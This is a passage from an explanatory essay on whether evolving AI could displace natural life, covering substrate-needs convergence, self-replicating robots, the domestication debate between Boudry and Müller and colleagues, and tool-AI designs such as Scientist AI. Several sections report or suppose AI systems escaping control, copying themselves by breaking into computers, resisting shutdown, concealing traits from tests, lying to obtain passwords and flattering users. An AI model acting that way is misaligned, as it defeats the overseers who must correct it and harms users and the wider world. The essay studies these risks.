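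Solar panels can also be built in deserts, where little grows. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, puts humanity's energy use in 1998 at about 12 trillion watts. At 40 watts per square metre, panels covering 300,000 square kilometres could supply that. This is about the size of Italy, or some 3 percent of the Sahara. But growth in energy use would soon use up this spare land. After five doublings the panels would fill the Sahara, and after nine they would cover all the land on Earth.

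Landowners decide whether to put solar panels on their fields and can have them removed, which is a real obstacle to machines taking land for themselves. Ownership is less of an obstacle to displacement, because an owner may earn more from a data centre than from a meadow. Meadows could then disappear gradually through leases that people sign.

### Would machines leave for space?

Machines do not need air, so they might prefer to be somewhere other than Earth. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) argues that the best places for machines and for people may differ, and that far more energy and material is available beyond Earth than on it. An AI that could gradually become independent in space would have less reason to seize control on Earth. It would also have a reason to avoid an early fight, which could cut off its supplies from Earth while its own industry was still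 fragile.

That second reason weakens as the machines become more self-sufficient. According to the paper itself, early cooperation is most plausible while they depend heavily on Earth. Once they could build everything they needed in space, a fight would no longer threaten their supplies.

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky does not think the size of the solar system offers natural life much protection. Machines that surrounded the Sun with collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he replies that the billionaire Bernard Arnault won't give you $77, the same proportion of his $170 billion, just because he is rich. This is a good answer to anyone who relies on abundance alone. But Arnault might well give $77 to something he cared about slightly, so the dispute depends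 on whether the machines would care about natural life even a little.

### Parts that outlive their purpose

Substrate-needs convergence is a theory about what self-sufficient machinery would do to the Earth's air, water and soil, even if its makers had given it good intentions. Self-sufficient machinery makes all its own replacement parts, and the theory does not apply to present AI. The philosopher Forrest Landry developed it, and Remmelt Ellen and Will Petillo have tried to explain it to AI safety researchers. A substrate is the material a system is made of, such as the silicon and metal in a computer or the carbon compounds and water in a cell.

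According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, self-sufficient machinery cannot, even in principle, be made compatible with biological life, so the only safe course is not to build it.

Petillo (2024), in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, sets out the reasoning in nine steps. In plainer words, they are:

1. No system can fully sense, predict and control its effects on the world.
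2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will therefore have effects that it did not foresee.
3. Some of its parts will come to favour their own growth more than the system intended.
4. Selection favours those parts over the ones that serve the original goals.
5. Holding back this selection takes more control than any system can have.
6. Parts that best serve their own needs therefore gradually replace the rest.
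7. The physical needs of machines and living things are incompatible.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. In the long run, the machines destroy all biological life as a side effect.

None of the parts has to want anything. For example, one design of cooling pump might happen to leak a chemical that kills the algae clogging it. Pumps of this design would break down less often than others, so the maintenance software would order more of them, and the river would become a little more poisonous every year. Neither the pump nor the software reasons about the river, so the theory differs here from instrumental convergence, which depends on reasoning.

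Roman Yen's summary of Landry's work, *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, explains why the needs of machines and living things would conflict. Carbon reactions generally take place between −100 and 500 degrees Celsius, and silica reactions between 500 and 3,000. Living things need oxygen and water, which rust metal. Nothing in nature eats machines, so the atoms machines take do not return to the cycle of life. Life could survive only behind a barrier that never had a hole, and the machines would have to maintain it because only they would be strong enough. People would have nothing to offer in return, because machines would be better at both physical and mental work.

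By Landry's estimate, which Ellen reports, the process would take less than 500 years to cause extinction across whole ecosystems.

The incompatibility in step 7 is less complete than it sounds. Chip factories use extreme heat and poisonous gases, but they do so indoors, and people live nearby. Ellen reasonably replies that people still run those factories and would stop coming to work if the factories poisoned them. That restraint would disappear if the machinery needed no workers.

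Petillo and Ellen also dispute the idea that machines would leave Earth for space. In *The Robot, the Puppet-master, and the Psychohistorian*, Petillo argues that leaving seems natural for a single clever robot but strange for a sprawling network of factories, which could expand into space while keeping every profitable site on Earth. Ellen compares the machines to an invasive species in Australia. The animals cannot collectively agree to move to another island, and any that stayed behind would keep breeding.

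### Impossible, or only risky?

Steps 1 and 2 are hard to deny. The claim of impossibility rests on step 5, and Petillo writes that proving it is "beyond the scope of this post". He aims only to show that the theory is plausible. In the discussion under *What if Alignment is Not Enough*, readers on both sides agreed that step 5 was the crux. One asked for a link to the proof but was asked to be patient instead.

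Ellen's argument for it is that a controller can correct only the effects it can measure and model, whereas selection acts on every physical effect that helps a part to persist, which is a far larger set. However, a controller can prevent one outcome without controlling most of what happens, as a goalkeeper does. A controller that failed to foresee the leaking pump could still test the river and replace the pumps. It would fail only if it never tested for that chemical, or tested too late. The history of CFC refrigerants supports Ellen about foresight but not about correction. People used them for more than 40 years before chemists realised that they could destroy the ozone layer. Governments then phased them out, and the layer has begun to recover.

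In a comment, Petillo reduces the dilemma to a formula:

*y* = *x*^*a* − *x*^*b*

Here *y* is the effect of AI on the world, where positive values are good, and *x* is the AI's capability. The exponent *a* is how fast the power to control grows with capability, and *b* is how fast the number of things that need controlling grows. At *x* = 100, with *a* = 1.1 and *b* = 1, the result is about +58. Swapping the exponents gives about −58. The formula shows that the theory holds only if *b* is larger than *a* for every self-sufficient system that anyone could build, but it gives no reason to think this is true.

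Petillo compares growth-seeking parts to cancer, which the immune system usually, but not always, suppresses. Cancer kills a smaller share of elephants than of people, even though elephants have many times as many cells, so more parts don't always mean less control. But Landry's barrier has to last forever, whereas an elephant's defences only have to last about 60 years.

"Forever" makes the theory sound more certain than it is. Suppose the chance of a fatal breach is 1 in 10,000 each year. If that chance stays the same, the chance of at least one breach is about 5 percent over 500 years and 63 percent over 10,000, and it approaches certainty as time goes on. But if the machinery learned from its mistakes and halved the yearly chance every century, the expected number of breaches would be 0.01 in the first century, 0.005 in the next, and so on, for a total of 0.02. The chance of a breach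 ever happening would then be about 2 percent, even though the controller would be imperfect in every century.

Defenders could reply that selection would push the chance up, and it might. The outcome would then depend on which force is stronger in a given system, and step 5 would become a claim about what might happen, not what must. A serious chance of losing all natural life would still be a strong reason not to build such machinery. Landry's critics often concede this, and some think the claim of impossibility weakens the case overall.

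### Cows, spare parts and a werewolf

Mitchell Porter, who debated the theory with Ellen online, asked why there are still cows in India. People could eat them, but most Hindus have refused to for a very long time. Porter accepts that the physical needs of machines would exert pressure, but he doubts that this pressure must defeat every instinct or culture that opposes it.

Another participant suggested that the custom works as a kind of welfare, because a family with too little land to graze a cow can still own one and let it wander. Ellen also replied that cows and people need nearly the same conditions and benefit each other, and that some people in India do slaughter cows. Ellen added that a person who eats meat stops growing at adult size, whereas machinery can keep expanding, so almost every part of it would have to show restraint. He also said that Hinduism, at about 4,000 years old,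 is too recent to matter on an evolutionary timescale.

This last reply is hard to reconcile with Landry's estimate of 500 years, since the Hindu example has already lasted eight times as long. Ellen can defend it by counting generations instead. About 160 human generations have passed in 4,000 years, and machines that replaced themselves every month would reach that number in 13 years. His point about mutual benefit is stronger. India's treatment of cows shows that a more powerful species can restrain itself towards one that gives it milk, but natural life might have nothing comparable to give machines.

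Other critics appeal to redundancy. Anders Sandberg, a philosopher who has worked with Landry on the limits of control, explained on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that unreliable processes can be combined into a very reliable one if each is good enough. If three monitors each give the wrong answer 1 percent of the time and err independently, a majority vote is wrong only about 0.03 percent of the time. But if each monitor is wrong 60 percent of the time, voting raises the error rate to 65 percent.

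Defenders of the theory reply that redundancy works in aircraft because their software doesn't constantly rewrite itself. One adds that even after two crashes and closer attention to safety, Boeing let an airliner leave the factory with a defect that caused a door panel to blow out in flight in 2024. Small lapses had combined into a large failure. But that aircraft landed safely, and inspectors checked the others. A more serious problem for redundancy is that errors under selection are not independent, so a variant that gets past one monitor will get past two more of the same design.

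An AI that cared about people might also foresee the danger and act to prevent it. One commenter compares it to a villager who has been bitten by a werewolf and learns that he will kill everyone he loves at the next full moon. He would presumably kill himself first. The defenders answer that this assumes the AI cares about people, keeps caring long enough to act, and has no other goal it values more. All of that is uncertain but possible, and anyone who claims impossibility has to rule it out.

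Some people object that the same reasoning would prove that humans must destroy the biosphere too. In *Lenses of Control*, Petillo replies that people depend on the biosphere, so they suffer when they damage it, and this restrains them. Machines would not be restrained in this way. This reply is the most persuasive part of the theory, and it doesn't rely on step 5. However, dependence has protected only the things people needed, so it didn't prevent the dodo's extinction.

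### Heat as a speed limit

The quickest way for machines to displace natural life would be to use it as raw material. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, calculated how fast microscopic robots could build copies of themselves this way. He found that they would be slowed by their method of copying themselves, how fast they could spread, their need for energy and particular chemical elements, and the resistance of ecosystems. He thought people's readiness to stop them mattered most.

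The robots would also produce heat. Freitas assumed that they would use about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of matter they transformed. Life on Earth has a dry mass of very roughly a trillion tonnes, so converting all of it would release about 10^23 joules. The amount of warming would depend on how long the conversion took.

| Time to convert everything | Heat released, in watts | Compared with all human energy use in 1998 |
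| --- | --- | --- |
| One week | 1.7 × 10^17 | 14,000 times |
| 20 months | 1.9 × 10^15 | 160 times |
| 100 years | 3.2 × 10^13 | 2.6 times |

Robots that finished in a week would give off about as much heat as the Earth receives from the Sun. Freitas calculated that robots slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4 degrees Celsius would need around 20 months to finish. Faster robots would give off more heat, so people would notice them sooner.

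Peter McCluskey objected that the robots would not have to convert everything they killed. They could turn a tenth of the living matter into copies of themselves and store the rest in a kind of stomach. This would let them spread about ten times as fast for the same heat, cutting the time from twenty months to two.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later survey of the field, repeats Freitas's conclusion that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. The computer scientist Bill Joy objected that a worldwide shield against such robots would itself be too dangerous to use.

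Heat does little to prevent a slow takeover, because robots that took a century would release only a few times as much heat as people did in 1998. Over longer periods, though, continued growth in energy use would make heat a limit again. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) quotes the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, who warned in 1969 that if human energy use kept growing at the rate of the time, within 200 years it would produce heat comparable to what Earth receives from the Sun. Starting from the 1998 figure, this would take 197 years at 5 percent growth a year and 484 years at 2 percent. At present, waste heat contributes very little to global warming compared with carbon emissions.

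Solar power largely avoids this limit, because panels mostly use light that would have warmed the ground anyway. But panels need land, and at 5 percent growth a year they would cover all the land on Earth in nine doublings, or about 130 years.

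## The view that AI will stay domesticated

Solar panels cover more land, and chips and copies of language models multiply, only because people want them. Some philosophers regard this as the most important fact about the evolution of machines. They think as long as people decide what to copy, AI will evolve to suit people, as dogs and wheat did.

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make the fullest version of this case in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), a reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection but deny that this would make it selfish.

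### More and less Darwinian

Boudry and Friederich borrow Godfrey-Smith's idea, from a 2009 book, that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. He placed evolving populations in an imaginary "Darwinian space" whose dimensions include how faithfully parents pass on their traits, how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck, and whether small changes in a trait make small differences to success. For example, a rabbit that runs slightly faster than another may be slightly more likely to survive.

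Wild rabbits are a typical Darwinian population. Empires are a marginal case, because they grow and shrink according to their strength but have no clear offspring. Most computer viruses are marginal too, because they reproduce without varying. AI also differs from the typical case in several ways:

| Dimension | Wild rabbits | AI models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inheritance | From two parents | From earlier models, and from any rival whose methods engineers can copy |
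| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, including redesign from scratch |
| Source of changes | Copying errors and the mixing of parents' genes | Largely engineers, who have some idea what a change will do |
| Selection | By foxes, disease and hunger | By companies, customers and regulators |

Boudry and Friederich think selection matters most. Lewontin's three conditions don't specify who or what selects, so a population bred by humans can satisfy them as well as a wild one. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. They reply that the difference greatly affects what a population becomes, even though it doesn't affect whether the population evolves. In their view, he uses a broad definition of natural selection to argue that AI will evolve, then a narrow one, in which selection is blind, to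 argue that it will be selfish.

The other dimensions are less reassuring. When developers borrow from one another, AI lineages mix, and Boudry and Friederich think this weakens natural selection somewhat. But bacteria also swap genes, as they acknowledge, and that helps bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, so being less typically Darwinian doesn't necessarily make a population less dangerous.

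### Dogs, cattle and chatbots

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, because most choose their own mates. Dogs qualify fully, and breeders have made many of them meek and obedient. Owners often put down a dog that attacks people, or at least stop it from breeding, and this harsh selection favours the opposite of selfishness.

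Boudry and Friederich think AI is in the same position. OpenAI decided what to build and release, so GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and leaving slightly different copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich also expect developers to remove systems that seem deceitful or power-seeking. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees that people select AI for usefulness, and concludes that the danger is flattery rather than domination. Chatbots that agree with everything have encouraged paranoia and even suicide in some users.

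A domesticated AI could still be dangerous. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could similarly select AI systems for killing. Boudry and Friederich would call those systems domesticated because people would control their reproduction.

Domestication also mainly benefits the breeder. Boudry and Friederich mention that humans and their livestock make up more than 96 percent of the mass of all mammals. They cite this as evidence of the power of human intelligence, but it is also evidence that domesticated populations can displace wild ones. Cattle replaced wild herds because people bred them and gave them the land, not because they escaped human control or sought to expand. Data centres could displace natural life in the same way, even if the AI they run stays entirely under human control.

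An intelligent AI might also work out what its selectors want and pretend to have those traits. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI would do this, but say the objection assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. For evolution to produce that selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without its designers stopping the trend. They know of no good reason to expect this. But Ofria's digital organisms, which evolved to play dead in his tests, show that selection can produce concealment without any selfish motive.

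Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems reproduced without supervision and competed for many generations, they would probably come to resist being switched off and pose a grave danger to human societies. As an extreme example, they cite Robotic Park, a scenario imagined by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in which millions of robots fight for control of a walled factory and the winners get to print their offspring.

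They add that an AI that escaped human control might plan its own improvements, so its evolution would still not be blind. This is little comfort, because planned selection serves whoever does the selecting, and people would no longer be doing it.

### What buyers select for

Companies select AI for profit, and that selection may not favour docility. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has not made other risky technologies more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because of regulation and partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

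Proponents of this view acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than nuclear power or aircraft. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on known failures, such as a loss of coolant, but a general AI can go wrong in far more ways. Engineers also understand aircraft much better than they understand AI models. Still, farmers bred crops for thousands of years without knowing about genes. They sometimes got a poisonous potato, but they could choose which plants to breed based on traits they observed.

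The comparison with airlines has another weakness. Airline passengers have good reason to pay for safety because they could die in a crash. Car buyers are less eager to pay for bonnets that reduce injuries to pedestrians. Wild animals and plants don't buy anything, so a market in AI would protect them only if customers or governments insisted on it.

Even the buyer can end up with something nobody wanted. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave groups of 20 AI agents arithmetic problems such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All the agents used the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong.

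In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers were free, but each token (a word or part of a word) that an agent wrote cost 1 unit. The researchers replaced bankrupt agents with new ones whose instructions were altered copies of a successful agent's. The agents did not know the payment rules and received no feedback.

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
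| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No payments, random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The second market put agents that wrote out their working at a disadvantage, although the model needed to do this to get the sums right and nobody was selecting for wrong answers. An agent that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round, while one that wrote 160 tokens lasted until the seventeenth. The surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

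The researchers had complete control over copying, so such control does not guarantee the traits people want. Yet the market with fines for mistakes produced accurate agents, and any customer who checked the answers in the other market would have noticed the problem. The experiment supports Boudry and Friederich where buyers can check what they buy, but many of the qualities that matter for safety are much harder to check than a sum.

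### The exchange of 2026

*Evolvable AI*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in April 2026, raised objections to comparing AI with livestock. Boudry replied in Quillette in May and published a longer version of the essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, on his own site. In that version, he quotes the objections and answers each one.

One objection was that open-weight models have no single breeder. Boudry says this was also true of medieval crops and dogs. People with different tastes bred them in many directions, and he thinks similar variety in AI makes it less likely that all AI will evolve towards the same selfish type.

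Müller and colleagues also argued that later users may undo a company's efforts. A company might select for docility, while a social media platform selects for holding people's attention and criminals select for skill at attacking computers. Boudry replies that the platform and the criminals are breeders too, and that any harm comes from their intentions, as it does when tobacco companies design addictive cigarettes. But smoking has killed tens of millions of people, so if cigarettes count as domesticated, keeping AI domesticated would rule out one cause of catastrophe and leave others.

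They had also pointed to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite themselves, as a step towards uncontrolled evolution. Boudry answers that which agents leave offspring depends largely on their scores on coding tests that people chose. He also doesn't think that selecting for intelligence must weaken control. Chess programs now play far better than any human and are no harder to switch off. But chess programs only play chess, so they are poor evidence about agents that can write code and send emails.

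Boudry concludes that the danger is real but distant. He thinks AI will probably escape into the wild at some point, through accident or malice. He then expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI hunting down escaped AI.

In July, PNAS published *Domesticated, not feral*, a letter condensing Boudry's argument, along with a reply from Müller and colleagues. Boudry then responded to most of the reply in *What Does AI Want?*

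Müller and colleagues began with the precautionary principle, arguing that the threat was too serious to wait until it became obvious. They noted that Hendrycks and a founder of the theory of major evolutionary transitions had reached similar conclusions. Boudry answers that rejecting a technology can also kill people. By his account, opposition to nuclear power led to tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution. Denmark and other countries suspended AstraZeneca's covid vaccine because of blood clots, although covid caused far more of them. He is more sympathetic to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "anti-catastrophe principle", which applies only to terrible and irreversible risks.

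Both sides go beyond the wording of the Rio Declaration, which covers only cost-effective measures. It does not require governments to plan for the worst outcome that any expert predicts, as Müller and colleagues want, or to reject a technology because someone can imagine a disaster, the view Boudry attacks. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents would easily count as cost-effective because few people would lose anything by it, and Boudry supports one. Complete central control over copying is a harder case because it could end open-weight models.

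Boudry also complains that many AI experts know too little biology and psychology to judge whether a machine could have goals of its own, though he is replying to two evolutionary biologists.

Müller and colleagues again warn that tests of behaviour can miss rare failures, and add that making a system more useful can make it harder to control. Boudry acknowledges some risk but says that dog breeders also worked without understanding genes. However, a breeder's mistake affected a few litters, whereas a company can run millions of copies of a faulty model.

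Müller and colleagues argue that deception could give AI leverage over people, which might help it gain the ability to copy itself with variation. Boudry replies that deception in biology benefits the deceiver, as when a moth with misleading wing markings leaves more offspring, whereas a language model gains nothing by misleading its users. He thinks such models imitate deceptive people because they learned from human writing, and that their goals are narrow and temporary. He may be right about motives, but Müller and colleagues' argument does not depend on them, because an agent that obtains a password by lying has it whatever its reason for lying.

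People might also give AI the drives it lacks. *Instrumental succession* grants that AI may have only the goals its controllers give it, but argues that they will protect and strengthen it for their own purposes. A bank might give its AI agent backup servers, a budget and defences against tampering just to keep its payments running. Together these would protect the agent much as a survival instinct would.

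Müller and colleagues cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves, in some cases by breaking into other computers. They accepted that this was not yet evolution, but thought it could lead to evolution. Boudry doesn't discuss these experiments in his response, even though they are the most direct challenge to his claim that AI is totally domesticated.

The last dispute was about a comparison with covid. In their April paper, Müller and colleagues had asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the covid virus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, whereas AI has no such history. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that the routes by which new diseases reach people were already known, and that stricter rules could have restricted them. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, and says it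 will be just as hard to predict which escaped AI systems will cause trouble. If he is right, this difficulty is a reason for stronger precautions.

### Cats, weeds and frogs

Farm animals and pets have often gone wild. One reader of Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. Escaped AI might likewise stay fairly docile, at least at first. But feral cats have helped to wipe out many island birds without becoming hostile to people, so a species' gentleness towards humans is a poor guide to how it will affect the rest of natural life.

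Selection by people can go wrong when they don't control reproduction, as it did with weeds in Asian rice fields. Farmers chose which rice to sow, but barnyard grass seeded itself. For centuries they pulled it up when they recognised it, so the plants that looked more like rice survived, and some kinds of barnyard grass now closely resemble rice seedlings.

Boudry compares AI to resistant bacteria and expects a stalemate, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But a parasite that can live on several hosts may survive the loss of one. A fungus that people have spread around the world has driven dozens of species of frogs and other amphibians to extinction while surviving on hardier ones. Similarly, AI that needed people to run its power stations could still survive the loss of other species.

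Boudry notes one exception, the large Ice Age mammals that humans drove to extinction. He argues that escaped AI would face obedient AI rather than big, dim animals. That would help natural life only if the owners of the obedient AI chose to defend it.

### Becoming one individual

People and AI might stop being separate competitors. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, considers how the two could become a single evolutionary individual, whose parts reproduce together. Most accounts of such transitions start with separate lineages, such as the two microbes that merged to form the ancestor of complex cells. In an "autogenic" transition, a lineage produces the new part itself and then begins to inherit it, as could happen with AI, which humans made.

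A lineage can also produce something that harms it. Rainey gives the example of a cancer that began in one dog and now spreads between dogs, evolving as its own lineage.

He describes three ways in which AI could affect human evolution:

- AI systems that never reproduce could change which people do well, much as other technologies have. This alone would not create a new individual.
- AI lineages that reproduce independently could form partnerships with people, though the partners would need ways to settle conflicts.
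- Each child could receive an AI copied from the ones the parents used. People and AI would then form families of their own, without any change to human DNA.

Rainey considers the last of these the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. His earlier paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes an experiment that shows how selection could act on a partnership. Researchers put equal numbers of red and green bacteria into 60 small wells, which made the mixtures look yellow. Every 48 hours they picked 30 wells and used each to start two new ones. When they picked at random, the green bacteria took over because they grew faster. When they picked the yellowest wells, selection between wells overcame the competition within them, and the mixtures were still yellow after 35 rounds.

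If the same happened with people and AI, human–AI partnerships would compete with one another, and perhaps with people who had no AI. People would not necessarily stay in charge. Rainey warns that they could become essential but subordinate, like mitochondria, the former bacteria that supply energy inside larger cells. Mitochondria are extremely numerous, so by this analogy people could lose control of their affairs without being displaced.

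The change would be slow if it depended on families, but companies could change much faster. Rainey imagines businesses that store their routines and knowledge in an AI. Their owners could then copy the AI to start new businesses and recruit new staff. Competition might favour businesses whose employees followed the AI's instructions. Somebody would still own every copy, so Boudry could call the AI domesticated even as it came to manage the employees.

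### Evidence that would separate the views

The best evidence would be who can start, stop and delete each copy of an AI. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will, at least at first, decide which systems receive computing power. Boudry's view will look stronger if that continues, and weaker if a growing number of copies run on computers whose owners never agreed to host them or if AI systems begin to choose their own successors.

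Researchers could also track a trait that developers are trying to remove, such as deception, across successive models. If selection works as Boudry expects, the trait should decline even on tests the developers have never seen. If it declines only on familiar tests, the models may be evolving as Ofria's programs did.

Rainey's idea needs different evidence. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, human–AI systems would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation. Researchers could check whether businesses that started from copies of the same AI resemble one another more than they resemble their rivals, and whether the resemblance lasts after the original staff leave.

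The strongest evidence for Müller and colleagues' view would be AI variants that persist against their owners' wishes. If escaped agents produced varied descendants, and the ones that were hardest to delete became more common, AI would no longer be domesticated. An old open-weight model that survives because thousands of people like it would not count, because those people choose to keep it. A computer worm that spreads for years without changing would not count either.

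## The view that controllable tools bring the benefits

Boudry and Friederich trust people to keep choosing docile machines. Defenders of tool AI would rather limit the options in advance, because they think society can have most of AI's benefits without autonomous general agents.

Google Maps, the classic example of a tool AI, works out the best route and displays it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes the example from Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and helped to popularise the idea of tool AI. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate the calculation from the action in nearly all software, and that a program that only displays its results has no reason to trick anyone.

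### Where three properties meet

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who wrote *Keep the Future Human*, would forbid only the combination of high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He uses examples like these to show how much lies outside it:

| System | High autonomy | Broad generality | Superhuman skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A bot that bids in auctions | Yes | No | No |
| A small language model | No | Yes | No |
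| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | No | No | Yes |
| An "oracle" that answers questions on any subject | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full artificial general intelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes |

He thinks systems with two of the properties would be more useful than systems with one, but also riskier and much more work to manage. He also doesn't think that being a tool is enough to make something safe. He compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger, since both can cause serious injury but the chainsaw stays where it is left.

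Aguirre wants people to make the important decisions themselves, and wants guarantees for whatever a machine does alone. Each guarantee would include a number and a reason to believe it. The maker of a warehouse robot, for instance, might have to state how often the robot will leave its marked area, as engineers state how often a brake will fail. Mathematicians can already prove simple properties of short programs, such as that a person can always shut the program down. Aguirre acknowledges that proving the same of a large AI model is a far more ambitious aim.

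He also admits in a note that the three properties are hard to separate, because increasing one a lot tends to increase the others. He mentions two possible remedies, training models that plan badly and building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Both have drawbacks. For example, a doctor who asks which of two treatments is more likely to work is asking what to do, so an oracle that refused to answer would be little use in a hospital.

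Narrowness is also hard to define, because even a single task like driving can require general knowledge. A driver has to know, for example, that a child may be following a ball that rolls into the road. Aguirre proposes a compromise in which developers spend perhaps half their computing budget on general training and half on one specialty, which would give a system superhuman skill in that field and ordinary competence elsewhere.

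### A scientist that does not act

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants to build a system that estimates what is true and has no goals for what happens next. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this system Scientist AI. One part generates theories that could explain the data. The other uses those theories to answer questions and gives each answer a probability.

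Such a system could help design experiments without carrying them out. Suppose two theories of a disease make the same prediction about mice but different predictions about rats. The system only has to identify this difference, and a person can then test the theories on rats. Bengio and colleagues accept that many human tasks require agency, but they don't think forming hypotheses does.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how training might keep hidden goals out. Language models learn by imitating human text, which is full of people who want things. Scientist AI would instead learn from text labeled with who claimed what. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that declares its product safe. The training data records that the company made the statement, and the system must assess separately whether the product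 is safe. In the same way, the system would treat a plea for survival in a novel as something to explain and would have no reason to copy it.

The other main rule is that training must never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. A system rewarded whenever its forecasts of bank failures come true could learn that a confident forecast starts a run on the bank. Under Bengio's rule, the training data is fixed beforehand, so the system gets no reward for starting a run. Later events can enter a future model's training data only as ordinary observations.

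Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for other systems. It would compare the chance of harm from an action with the chance of harm from doing nothing, using log-odds, which for a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Suppose an agent proposes to install a software patch. The system puts the chance of serious harm at 1 in 10,000 without the patch and 1 in 1,000 with it:

ln(0.001 / 0.999) − ln(0.0001 / 0.9999) ≈ 2.3

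If the owner has set the limit at 1, the guardrail blocks the patch. The rule depends on the proportional change in risk, so it would also block a patch that raised the risk from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million, an increase most people would accept.

The 2026 paper includes a proof about the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Before training, a developer could in principle group all possible predictors by how badly they fit the data. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the factor by which training might raise that share. If *R* were 1 in a billion and *C* were 1,000, to use invented numbers, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most 1 in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because a major deception needs many false answers that fit together,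 and that *C* is small because training never rewards the deception. These arguments are plausible, but the theorem doesn't give real values for *R* or *C*.

The paper acknowledges that its proof does not cover misuse, honest mistakes, several predictors working together, or the safety of an agent built around a predictor. It also specifies what the labelling of sources must achieve but does not provide a finished method. Scientist AI is therefore a detailed design, and nobody yet knows how well a full-scale version would perform compared with the agents that companies already sell.

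### Many services instead of one mind

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, doubted that general intelligence had to take the form of a single agent. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a large and growing collection of services, each doing a bounded job with bounded resources and time. For a new bridge, one service might survey the ground, another propose designs and a third test them against floods. The council would then choose a design. None of the services would have the goal of getting the bridge built, but together such services could do almost anything, including develop new services.

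Aguirre favours systems made of several parts because people can inspect what passes between the parts. He concedes that such systems may take more engineering than one enormous neural network, but hopes that limits on computing power would make them the cheaper option.

Whether the services remain separate tools depends largely on who connects them. If the design service sends its plans straight to the testing service, which orders the steel and hires the crane, the council's services together act as an agent. Combining safe parts also doesn't guarantee a safe whole, which is one reason Bengio and colleagues leave combinations of predictors to future work. Drexler didn't dismiss such dangers. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

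### Who is in control?

A chain of services can gradually turn into an agent, so a useful limit needs a way to measure how far that change has gone. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, offer a five-level scale in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). The travel examples below illustrate their levels.

| Level | What the model controls | A travel company's version | Who is in control |
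| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Translates a customer's email | A person |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | Sends the email to refunds or to sales | A person decides how things are done, the system when |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | Searches a timetable for the right dates | A person decides what is done, the system how |
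| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue, and what to do next | Searches, compares and books until the trip is complete | A person decides which functions exist, the system the rest |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writes its own program to book with a railway that nobody connected it to | The system |

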